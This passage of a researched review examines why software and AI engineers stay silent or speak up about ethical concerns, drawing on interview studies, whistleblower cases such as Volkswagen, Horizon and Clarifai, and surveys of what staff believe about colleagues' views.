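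On another job, he worked on software that used a property's GPS coordinates to decide whether the owner could get insurance. The client wanted the coordinates rounded down, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. The consultant had lost belongings in a flood himself and knew that people needed flood insurance. He proposed adding a third answer, besides yes and no, to mark properties right on the boundary for further checking. The client cut him off and said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, so he quit.

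The two cases differed because the crane firm wanted accurate results, while the insurance client did not want to discuss them. Nothing in his account suggests that he cared more about cranes than about flood insurance. The dispute left him anxious and depressed. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave easily if anyone asked him to do something unethical. An engineer who does this could leave without ever telling his employer that he objected.

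The other participant was a contractor at a marketing consultancy, which assigned them to build a model for a high-interest lender. The model would find customers likely to take on "unsustainable amounts of debt". Changing the code could not have resolved this concern, because the model's purpose was to find such people. The consultancy also worked for oil, firearms and tobacco companies, so another assignment might have been no better.

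The contractor tried to escalate but failed, and spent several weeks in bed with serious depression, unable to face work emails. They eventually left and later moved into public service. The contractor guessed that the client never got a working model, because nobody else on the project had much skill in software development. Another interviewee did hear that a client had cancelled a project after he resigned from it. A third engineer turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly.

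### What colleagues can learn from an objection

Participants used many other tactics, some of which hid their objections from everyone else. The last column of this table is inferred from each tactic, because Widder and colleagues did not interview the participants' coworkers.

| Tactic | Example | Outcome | What colleagues could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a technical fix | Turn off an app's tracking of employees when they leave the work site | The manager shared the privacy concern but refused because of the extra work | The engineer objects to the present design |
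| Argue from the employer's interest | Say that the team is too small to build facial identification | The project moved to a less worrying use | The engineer thinks the plan is impractical |
| Work slowly or badly | Write a deliberately poor tool for getting past spam filters | Not reported | Nothing, unless the engineer tells them |
| Ask for reassignment | Move to another project | The original project continued | The engineer wanted other work, and perhaps why |
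| Give an ultimatum | Refuse to roll out a rushed hospital update, even if it means dismissal | Managers reconsidered the update | The engineer objects strongly |

An engineer can act successfully on an ethical commitment without revealing it, as the facial identification case shows. A machine-learning researcher worried that software that identifies people in pictures would lead to surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, largely by pointing out that they lacked the staff for anything harder. A colleague who heard only the staffing argument would not have known that the researcher had an ethical objection, or that he might support a similar objection from them.

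Earlier interview studies had found similar caution. According to Widder and colleagues, Madaio and co-workers reported in 2020 that some practitioners argued less strongly for fairness because they feared for their careers, and Wong described in 2021 how user interface designers resisted in softer ways. If many engineers at a firm disguise their objections, each may think the others care only about budgets and deadlines. Pluralistic ignorance could arise this way even if all of them object.

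### Money, visas and friendly bosses

Whether an engineer could risk objecting often depended on circumstances outside work. The insurance consultant's parents had promised not to let him become homeless. Another interviewee no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Others had families to support. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which let foreigners work for a sponsoring employer, must leave the country if they lose their job and can't find another quickly, so they take whatever job is available.

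Raising concerns could endanger a person's career as well as their current job. An interviewee at a humanitarian organisation tried to stop a project that matched people with employers, because nobody was vetting the employers properly. He quoted the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers, which gave him an argument, as defenders of codes would hope, but did not protect him. A director told him that he could not be fired under his contract, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over".

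Workplace culture had less predictable effects. Several participants found it harder to object under hostile or authoritarian managers, but some found it harder because their boss was friendly. One said that working remotely helped him care less about his manager's opinion. Employees who trust their manager can feel safer objecting, but they can also feel that they are betraying someone they like. The interviews show both effects, but only a comparison of many teams could show which is usually stronger.

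### Feeling alone and finding others

An interviewee who had become a Buddhist and no longer wanted to work on weapons said he felt "kind of like an outcast" at his office. It may be that nobody there agreed with him, since people who object to weapons often avoid the defence industry, or some colleagues may have kept similar doubts to themselves. Widder and colleagues' interview guide included a question about whether friends or colleagues had been in a similar situation, but none about what colleagues thought of the project. The interview is therefore evidence that he felt isolated, but not of pluralistic ignorance.

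Another engineer searched the company's staff directory and internal website for allies, found people "who cared about the same things", and started reading and discussion groups on ethics. Unlike private chats, such groups can give members common knowledge of who else cares, but the company may still not change. One survey respondent took concerns to executives and started an employee discussion group, then left after seeing no progress.

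One interviewee suggested that leaders, too, sometimes don't know how individual employees feel until those employees "raise a stink", after which work may pause. This interviewee thought an ultimatum works better when a company risks losing many employees at once, but hardly anyone in the study mentioned collective action. The contractor from the marketing consultancy had tried to organise a union alone.

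*Power and Play* (2024) describes a study in which teams played a game designed to prompt discussion of AI ethics and then gave individual interviews. How free participants were to criticise depended on whether their manager was in the room and how they thought their teammates viewed critical topics. Colleagues often regarded criticism as too negative, and time pressure limited discussion to problems with a technical solution. An engineer's objection to a product's whole purpose could therefore go undiscussed, even among colleagues who would have agreed.

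### Silence in a company that encouraged candour

Interviews about past disputes rely on memory, but researchers who study one company for years can follow how silence develops. *Speaking up, falling silent* (Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck, 2026) draws on a six-year study of a newly established technology company. The company had a candid climate and employees managed their own work, but some had much clearer roles than others. The occupational groups worked in silos and were strongly divided by gender.

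Under these conditions, some groups came to speak up more than others. Einola and colleagues theorised that this imbalance shaped shared beliefs about whose knowledge counts and whose voice is legitimate. These beliefs marginalised some employees and became part of a persistent toxic culture.

Morrison and Milliken traced organisational silence to managers who fear criticism and centralise decisions. This company had neither a general reluctance to speak nor close control from above, yet some of its staff still fell silent. One plausible reason is that people with vague roles must show that a matter concerns them before they can object, while people with clear roles can object as recognised experts. Einola and colleagues studied only this company, so they could not compare it with a similar one where everyone's role was clear.

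People in less technical jobs may be especially exposed to mistreatment. *Early Career Female IT Professionals' Voice (and Silence) as Coping Mechanisms* reports yearly interviews over four years with women working on information systems. Those in business or design roles were prone to being mistreated, and they coped both by speaking up and by staying silent. In *Power and Play*, age, gender and experience affected who could credibly raise a concern. Women in Olson and colleagues' survey spoke up to senior colleagues more often than men did, but a person can speak up often without being treated as an authority.

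These employees could know exactly what their colleagues think of a product and still keep quiet, because they expect others to discount anything they say. A clear right to be consulted might help them more than an announcement that most of the staff share their concern.

### Five years of responsible-AI work

Responsible AI is the industry's usual name for work intended to make AI systems fair, transparent, private and safe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do or encounter this work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments.

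Awareness of fairness and explainability has clearly grown. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers had never thought of either as relevant to their jobs. In some studies, including Holstein and colleagues' from 2019, teams reacted to bias only after outsiders had reported it. In more recent studies, even practitioners with no formal responsibility for these issues can explain why they matter.

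Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023, so differences between the two rounds could not come from recruiting people who were keener on AI ethics the second time. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Part of what they reported was a second-order belief, meaning a belief about how seriously other people now took the subject.

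Incentives have changed too. Early efforts depended heavily on individual advocates, but many companies have since created specialised jobs, internal rules and regular fairness tests. Some now count documentation towards performance targets. Madaio and colleagues found in 2024 that data scientists and product managers were adapting fairness checklists to their own work, whereas practitioners in earlier studies rarely used them. Advocates often cite regulation, reputation or customer demand to win managers' support. These arguments have the same drawback as the staffing argument in the facial identification project, because colleagues may hear only a concern about legal risk.

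Support from employers has improved least. More than 120 of the 161 studies (about three quarters), from the earliest to the most recent, mentioned that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. This does not mean that three quarters of companies did so. Many participants worked on responsible AI themselves, so they were well placed to notice a shortage of staff and time but also likely to resent it. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research and might be expected to emphasise progress, which makes their unflattering conclusion about support more credible.

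Jobs dedicated to AI ethics have not always been secure. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States, describes repeated layoffs over three years and small teams that relied on contractors and volunteers. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", the strain of defending fairness where delivery always comes first. Deng and colleagues also found reports of coworkers who avoided responsible-AI work because other projects had more resources. A new employee who saw this might wrongly conclude that those coworkers did not care about fairness.

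Greater awareness does not necessarily mean stronger ethical commitments. In the interviews for *From Values to Frameworks*, many AI practitioners answered ethical questions by referring to the law, company policy or business practice. One software engineer argued that AI would not be to blame for its misuse, just as a note-taking program would not be to blame if someone used it to plan a robbery. This view of responsibility would permit engineers to build almost any tool, even if customers could misuse it.

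### AI researchers who expect somebody to build it anyway

Deng and colleagues noted that researchers have seldom studied responsible-AI work at leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research, in which AI systems would help build their own successors, as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI.

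Everyone then working at a leading company said people there regularly discussed this possibility. One said that leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics, by contrast, said that a researcher who brings up such scenarios risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Widder and colleagues had suspected that their participants felt isolated partly because they worked outside technology-centred companies, where like-minded colleagues are easier to find. These accounts are consistent with that explanation.

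Participants generally said that their coworkers held similar views, but Field and colleagues did not question the coworkers to check. The researchers found ten of the 25 participants through professional connections or other participants' recommendations. This could make opinion look more uniform than it is, although the researchers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. If the participants are right about their coworkers, many staff at these companies know that their colleagues are worried too, and they carry on with the work.

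Jasmine Sun, a journalist who holds long off-the-record conversations with researchers at these companies, described some of their reasons in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast. When she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. She said some kept building because they were optimistic about the long run, and others because they wanted to secure their own future. Many also believed that somebody would build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, whatever they did. Sun summed up this attitude as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it". Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026) for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* likewise described leading companies as too focused on racing while safety fell behind.

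A researcher who believes this may be sincerely committed to safety and still see resignation as futile, because competitors would continue. The belief is also convenient for someone with a very well-paid job, and an interviewer cannot easily tell whether it is a reason or an excuse. The interviews also don't show whether these researchers would stop if competitors did, or would use the chance to get ahead. The companies face a coordination problem only if the researchers would stop.

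Off-the-record conversations may be more candid than a survey, but readers cannot check them, and Sun did not say how many researchers gave each reason. Her account also suggests that some opinions are still risky to express. According to Qureshi's summary, "doomer", a dismissive term for people who are pessimistic about AI and want to slow it down, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Researchers could still discuss AI's dangers openly inside the companies, because talking about a danger is different from proposing that the company slow down. A researcher could know that everyone on her team is worried and still not know how many of them would support a pause.

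## Scandals and whistleblower cases: who knew and who spoke

Widder and colleagues heard only the engineers' side of each dispute. When a dispute goes to court or a public inquiry, investigators can also obtain emails and question the managers. Their records sometimes establish who knew about a problem, when they knew, and who else was present.

### Volkswagen engineers who objected and carried on

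Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. The software recognised the standard driving pattern of a laboratory test and switched the car to a cleaner mode. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. When the company pleaded guilty in 2017, it agreed to a statement of facts with the US Department of Justice that records several occasions when engineers objected.

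In May 2006 an engineer emailed colleagues about similar software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. The engineer called it pure "cycle-beating" and warned that they could not use it in that form for the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected to the software with their supervisors' support and took the matter to the head of engine development. Employees explained the software's purpose at a meeting in about November. The head of department decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

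After the meeting, the cheating was common knowledge among everyone present, though perhaps the number of people who still objected was not. Somebody could have proposed a joint refusal, but the most powerful person in the room proposed secrecy instead. The agreed statement refers to concerns about the software's "propriety", which could include both a moral objection and a fear of prosecution, so it is unclear which mattered more to the objectors.

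More objections followed. In 2012 engineers suspected that cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road. They explained this to two senior supervisors using an illustrative document, which each supervisor told them to destroy. The engineers then made the cheating more precise by having the car check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Some of them raised concerns about this change too and asked their superiors to decide, and a supervisor approved it in about April 2013. Like most respondents to the 2018 Stack Overflow survey, they may have held management responsible for the decision.

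In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2016), James Liang, an engineer who helped make the software work, admitted attending meetings in March 2007 at which colleagues described the emissions system to federal and Californian regulators and left out the software. In 2014, after outside researchers had measured high emissions on the road, he and others discussed how to answer the regulators without revealing the cause. Since they planned a false answer together, each must have known that the others knew. They could still have misjudged how uncomfortable the others were, and neither plea agreement records what they privately thought of the plan.

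In August 2015, almost nine years after the November 2006 meeting, supervisors approved a script for hiding the software from California's air regulator. At a meeting with the regulator the next day, an employee disobeyed and said that some cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. As the company prepared to confess, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. Several employees had understood a company lawyer's remarks as a suggestion to do so.

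A court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025. One of them, the first Volkswagen employee to admit the deception to the American authorities, received a suspended sentence of a year and ten months, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison. The presiding judge said that many people had developed the engines in a very hierarchical system, and that prosecutors had not charged everyone who played a key role. He also accused witnesses of deliberately giving false or vague evidence, so the 175-day trial may not have identified everyone who knew. The verdict was open to appeal, and dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported in November on a further trial of six former managers and employees.

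### Horizon and the sub-postmasters who thought they were alone

The British Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, to detect missing money in its branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people, mostly the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could make accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

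Fujitsu's support engineers recorded faults in a shared database, the Known Error Log. Engineers who used it knew about bugs and could see that their colleagues knew too. But an engineer could fix a fault without knowing that the Post Office was telling a court that Horizon was reliable. Other people knew about both the bugs and the prosecutions. In 2010 Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and notes of their meeting recorded a risk that it would damage confidence in Horizon and affect legal cases. In 2013 a lawyer advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without disclosing bugs he knew about. The engineer later told the public inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness.

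Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team until 2004, told the BBC programme *Panorama* in 2015 that staff could alter branch records remotely. The Post Office denied it, but his evidence later helped the sub-postmasters win their case.

The sub-postmasters knew much less about one another than the engineers did. Many recalled that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems, so each had reason to suspect their own mistake or a dishonest assistant. Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, and later that year a group of sub-postmasters met and began campaigning together. Learning about one another helped them to act, but they were Horizon's users and victims, and had less to lose by speaking than an engineer still employed at Fujitsu.

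### Clarifai's closed room

Fujitsu's support engineers could at least see that Horizon had faults. At Clarifai, a New York start-up that makes image-recognition software, some of the people building a system reportedly did not know what it was for.

Clarifai joined Project Maven, the military programme that Nolan objected to at Google, in 2017. Eight engineers and researchers worked on it in a room with paper over the windows that staff nicknamed "The Chamber of Secrets". *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (Bend Bulletin, 2018) cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that even this team did not fully realise what the project was. When staff asked about it in meetings, the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, described government work on "analytics" or "surveillance" that would save lives. Employees discovered the Maven contract by reading documents on the company's internal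 systems.

The company disputes this account. In Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler wrote that everyone on the team knew the nature of the work and that two employees who no longer wanted to take part had moved to other projects. He also said in NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* that he had briefed everyone he asked to participate. But a member of the team told NPR that many people in the room were not entirely clear how the technology would be used. Both accounts could be accurate if Zeiler described image analysis for the government but said little about drones.

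One engineer left the project immediately after a meeting with the Defense Department that included frank talk of killing, as one would expect if the engineer had previously kept quiet for lack of facts. At Volkswagen, by contrast, engineers who already knew the facts objected, lost the argument and kept working.

Even after Clarifai's staff learned about Maven, they did not know what their colleagues thought of it. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reported that even those who objected found it hard to say how many others objected. An executive cited an internal poll with a positive result but gave no figures. The company had only about 100 employees, so evidently people in a small workforce do not always know one another's opinions.

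Two Clarifai employees made their objections public. Amy Liu, who worked on Maven, complained to the Defense Department in June 2018 about an alleged security breach, which Clarifai denied, and then told *Wired* about the project. She later declined to speak to Bloomberg because of a settlement. Liz O'Sullivan, who explained the company's products to customers, spent weeks on a letter asking Zeiler whether the company would vet how customers used its technology, and sent it to the whole staff in January 2019. About a week later, Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably find its way into autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan resigned the next day.

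O'Sullivan wrote as "we", on behalf of a group of concerned employees, so other objectors could learn from her letter that they were not alone. The letter did not show that they were a majority, and they may not have been, since NPR also found that plenty of staff were comfortable with Maven. She told UNC Alumni, her university's alumni association, that after resigning she had "pretty much given up hope" of a career in technology, but she later helped found a company that monitors AI systems.

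### When nobody at the firm can see the purpose

Better briefings would not have answered all of O'Sullivan's questions. In the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), she wrote that a technology worker had no way to tell whether Maven would only count objects, as the Pentagon claimed, or become a targeting system for autonomous drones. The supplier's managers may not know either, because a customer can decide on a new use after receiving the software.

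Large firms also hide the purpose of work by building general tools. Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, worked on searching in several languages. He did not think his research could be part of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, until he noticed that someone had added Chinese to his project's list of languages. Nolan said in the same newspaper story that most engineers at Google would struggle to be sure they were not contributing to such projects. One storage system, for example, serves Google's search engine, maps and email.

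Firms have ordinary reasons for secrecy, including promises to customers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that full transparency can cause problems while teams are still exploring an idea. Managers may therefore compartmentalise work without intending to prevent objections, but doing so can still prevent them.

It also makes individual responsibility harder to judge. An engineer who has no reason to suspect a harmful use cannot object to it. But papered windows are a reason to ask questions, and anyone who saw them and preferred not to ask was partly choosing not to know. Poulson did ask, and he quit the day after Google's head of AI showed him a draft email rejecting complete transparency for all employees.

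### Thirty whistleblowers

Any of these cases could be unusual, so it helps to compare many. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, gathering facts from interviews, newspapers and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, so they are indirect evidence about software engineers.

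Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. The obvious explanation is that internal reports failed and people looked for someone more independent. The choice of cases could also account for some of this shift, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no need to approach a regulator and is unlikely to become a notable whistleblower. But Beri and Baker point out that an earlier study without this bias towards famous cases found a similar shift.

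Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13 per cent) sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but two were later identified. The share of all whistleblowers who seek anonymity is probably higher, since cases with a named person attract more publicity.

Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 13 to 17 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, or 43 to 57 per cent. They knew of harm in 13 cases and could not tell in another four. The range reflects only this missing information and does not include the margin of error, which would be about 18 percentage points even for a random sample of 30.

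At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives. Compartmentalisation affects such people least, so the study reveals little about employees who never had enough information to report anything. It also reveals little about those who knew and stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected some facts about colleagues who did not report, but found them too sparse and imprecise to publish separately. They found that at least 47 per cent of the whistleblowers had faced social pressure against speaking, such as a culture that discouraged it, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report. These people spoke anyway, so explaining someone else's silence by either obstacle would also require knowing how strong it was and what else was at stake.

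### Named and anonymous cases in technology

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, has published cases from AI and large technology firms. Six of the cases involve people who gave their names.

| Person and firm | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company knew its products caused harm and concealed it | Her testimony influenced EU and British laws on online services |
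| Jack Poulson, Google | The censored search engine for China | His campaigning contributed to the end of the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked publication of research on AI's risks | She lost her job, and Google set up a responsible-AI unit |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety problems | He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features and kept the product on sale |
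| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | An exit agreement that barred criticism of the company | The agreements came under public scrutiny |

According to AIWI, all six people tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed every time, whereas few problems in the Finnish survey led to any change. But AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and a complaint that changes something is more likely to attract attention. It also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them. Where other employees were protesting too, as over Dragonfly, it is hard to know how much one person's resignation contributed.

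AIWI also lists 16 anonymous cases, all reported by journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Anonymous sources account for 73 per cent of its 22 cases, compared with 13 per cent of the cases that Beri and Baker studied. A list that includes unnamed sources in news reports will always contain more anonymous cases than a list of famous people, so the difference may not mean that AI workers have become more cautious.

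In one of the 2026 cases, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and identify which employees had seen the information. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but employees who know about such a tool may hesitate to tell a colleague in writing that a project worries them. That would make it harder for them to find out whether others agree.

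Another 2026 case is hard to classify as whistleblowing against an employer. In January the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and engineers at the company expressed concern internally. The pressure came from a customer, and the engineers' concern alone does not show that they disagreed with their managers.

### Concerns that never become cases

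The public learns about a case because something went badly wrong or because somebody spoke. This can make speaking up look far more dangerous than it usually is. Suppose 1,000 engineers raise concerns and 50 of them suffer career harm for it. If half of those 50 cases become public, but only 2 per cent of the other 950 do, the public hears of 25 engineers who suffered and 19 who did not. Harm occurs in 57 per cent of the known cases, the top of Beri and Baker's range, although it happened to only 5 per cent of those who raised concerns.

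The true rate could also be much higher than 5 per cent, since the known cases fit many different totals. They also don't show how often people settle a concern quietly. For example, the consultant whose firm looked into his concern about crane software would never have appeared in a newspaper or on a list of whistleblowers.

To estimate how often firms settle concerns, researchers would need a complete record of the concerns employees raised at a group of firms, including those that managers settled quickly. Even that record would omit engineers who recognised a problem and told nobody, and colleagues who never had the facts.

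## What staff believe about their colleagues' views

Even a complete record of the concerns raised at a firm would not show what the engineers who kept quiet believed about one another's views. No study appears to have asked a technology firm's engineers both for their own view of a practice and for a guess at how many colleagues share it. In *Pluralistic ignorance*, Halbesleben and Buckley (2004) noted that the concept had only just reached management research, including business ethics.

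### Two surveys that come close

Pierce and Henry (1999), in *An exploration of differences in judgements of computer ethical behavior*, posted a questionnaire to 2,551 randomly chosen members of the Association of Information Technology Professionals, and 356 (about 14 per cent) replied. More than half were managers, and only 26 called themselves programmers and 11 software engineers. Respondents read nine short cases and rated the action in each from 1 (strongly approve) to 5 (strongly disapprove). They then guessed how their co-workers and their company would rate it. Five of the cases follow.

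| What somebody did | Own rating | Guess for co-workers | Guess for company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a friend's licensed software to use at work | 4.32 | 3.31 | 4.25 |
| Played games on a computer whose time the company pays for | 4.38 | 3.60 | 4.44 |
| Kept browsing the company's system after reporting a security flaw | 4.60 | 4.07 | 4.67 |
| Gave a division awards without mentioning the programmer behind its discovery | 4.52 | 4.36 | 3.47 |
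| Locked out colleagues for 24 hours because they had not logged out properly | 3.76 | 3.94 | 3.95 |

Respondents disapproved more strongly than they thought their co-workers would in seven of the nine cases, and by an average of 0.4 points across all nine. On average they expected the company to be as strict as they were, which is unsurprising because many of the cases involve misusing its computers. The awards case is different because the programmer loses out. There, respondents expected their co-workers to side with the programmer and the company to object much less. An engineer who objects to a profitable product also disagrees with the company, so the large gap over copied software may be a poor guide to what she expects of her colleagues.

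The co-workers never gave their own ratings, so it is unclear whether these gaps are errors. Members of a professional association who return an ethics questionnaire may be stricter than their co-workers. They may also overrate their own ethics, since people tend to think they are more honest than average. In a later article, *Judgements about computer ethics*, Pierce and Henry (2000) also reported clear differences between respondents whose organisations had a code on computer technology and those whose organisations did not.

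In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces language models. They analysed the replies of 327 researchers who had recently published at least two papers at NLP's main conferences. The researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their peers would agree, so their guesses could be checked against the actual answers.

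One statement expressed an ethical commitment, that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Fifty-nine per cent agreed, and the average guess of that share was 57 per cent. Guesses about two other statements were much less accurate. Seventy-four per cent agreed that ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with scientific progress, while the average guess was 59 per cent. Only 25 per cent thought that better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical problems of current systems, but the average guess was 47 per cent. Many of these researchers therefore thought their peers took a more technical view of ethics than they actually did.

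The accurate result on misuse may be partly due to luck. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its band. Random choices would average 50 per cent, which is close to the truth only when opinion is fairly evenly split. All three average guesses were within ten points of 50. The respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, about 21 points.

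The respondents were also guessing the views of people across a whole research field, and only 22 per cent of them worked in industry. Opinion can differ sharply between academia and industry. For example, 82 per cent of the academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 per cent of those in industry. A researcher at a technology firm could therefore misjudge her own team's views even if she was right about the field as a whole.

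Other surveys have asked AI researchers to guess their peers' forecasts. Forecasts are not ethical views, but the guesses do show how well these researchers know what their peers think. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts in AI research and policy guessed that their group's median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 would be 32 per cent, when it was 50 per cent. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers overestimated the chance their peers would give of an AI system with subjective experience by 2034, guessing about 44 per cent when the median was 25 per cent. But when asked in which year their peers would expect the chance to reach 50 per cent, they guessed 2074 on average, when the median was 2050, so on this question they overestimated their peers' scepticism. A researcher who finds a gap between engineers' views and their colleagues' guesses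 should therefore check that it persists when the question is worded differently.

### Why ratings of ethical culture are a rough substitute

Researchers have much more often asked engineers to rate the ethics of their workplace as a whole. A recent example is Claussen's *Early-Career Engineers' Views of the Ethical Climate of Professional Engineering Workplaces* (2026). The Royal Academy of Engineering also asked about ethical culture in its audit.

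An engineer's rating of her firm's ethical culture combines her beliefs about managers, rules, past incidents and colleagues. She might rate the culture as poor because managers bury complaints, even though she knows that everyone on her team shares her objection. Another engineer might rate it as strong because nobody complains, unaware that her colleagues are afraid to. Researchers also cannot tell whether either rating is wrong, because they have no count to compare it with. They could check an engineer's guess that 30 of her 100 colleagues object to a feature by counting the objectors.

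### Students who thought their peers were happier with drinking

The best-known measurements of pluralistic ignorance come from American students. In the early 1990s, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) recounts that students typically rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. In an earlier survey by other researchers, fewer than 20 per cent of students chose one of the two most permissive statements about drinking as their own view, but over 60 per cent chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

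Schroeder and Prentice then tried to correct the mistake. In their first weeks at Princeton, 452 new students watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol and discussed it for 20 minutes. In some groups, an older student explained that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and the group discussed why. The other groups discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 students answered a questionnaire. Those who had learned about the misperception reported 3.10 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05.

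The students' estimates don't fit the explanation that correcting a false belief about peers changed their behaviour. At the start, students rated the average student's comfort with drinking 0.78 points higher than their own on an 11-point scale. By the follow-up, the gap had fallen to 0.25 points, and it had shrunk about equally in both kinds of group. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that the discussion had probably weakened the pressure to follow the drinking norm without changing what students thought the norm was.

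The result is also statistically fragile. The difference in drinking only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and the analysis treated the 143 students as independent. They had attended the discussions with the people they lived among, who may well have influenced how much they drank, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. A student can also cut down on drinking without waiting for four others to join in.

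### Support for climate action

The largest measurement of what people believe about others' views concerns climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) drew on a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to help address climate change, but people guessed that only 43 per cent of others would. The gap averaged 28.7 percentage points across countries, ranging from about 12 in Thailand to 44 in Guinea.

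Part of this gap may exist because the 69 per cent figure is too high. People can tell an interviewer that they would give up some income without having to do it, and some of them might not follow through. If only 50 per cent would, the average guess of 43 per cent would be nearly right. The same doubt would apply to a survey of engineers, whose colleagues may have good reason to discount some of what they say about their principles.

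Powdthavee and Geiger described the evidence on correcting people's beliefs about their colleagues' views as mixed, with the best results where those beliefs are far from the truth. Telling engineers how many of their colleagues hold a view might therefore achieve little at a firm where they already guess fairly well.

### Recruits who learned what their peers thought

A field experiment in the Norwegian military is more relevant to speaking up at work. In *Targeting Attitudes to Combat Sexual Harassment*, Folke, Hanson and colleagues (2026) studied 949 recruits, 42 per cent of them women, who shared 195 rooms during an eight-week boot camp. In a survey, 44 per cent of the previous year's recruits had agreed that sexualised jokes can be called sexual harassment, 30 per cent had disagreed and the rest had taken neither side. When the new recruits guessed the result, 33 per cent wrongly thought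 that more had disagreed than agreed.

The misperception was smaller than in the climate survey, because two thirds of recruits guessed correctly which side was larger. It also did not amount to pluralistic ignorance, since fewer than half of the earlier recruits had agreed with the statement.

The recruits answered a long survey on their phones when they enrolled. In randomly chosen rooms, the survey included the correct answer and the fact that women and men receive similar ratings for their military service. Folke and colleagues then measured tolerance of harassment with three questions, one about jokes and two about women's place in the military. Tolerance was 0.45 standard deviations lower in the informed group immediately afterwards, and still 0.23 lower eight weeks later. Because the informed recruits received both facts, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from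 learning about their peers.

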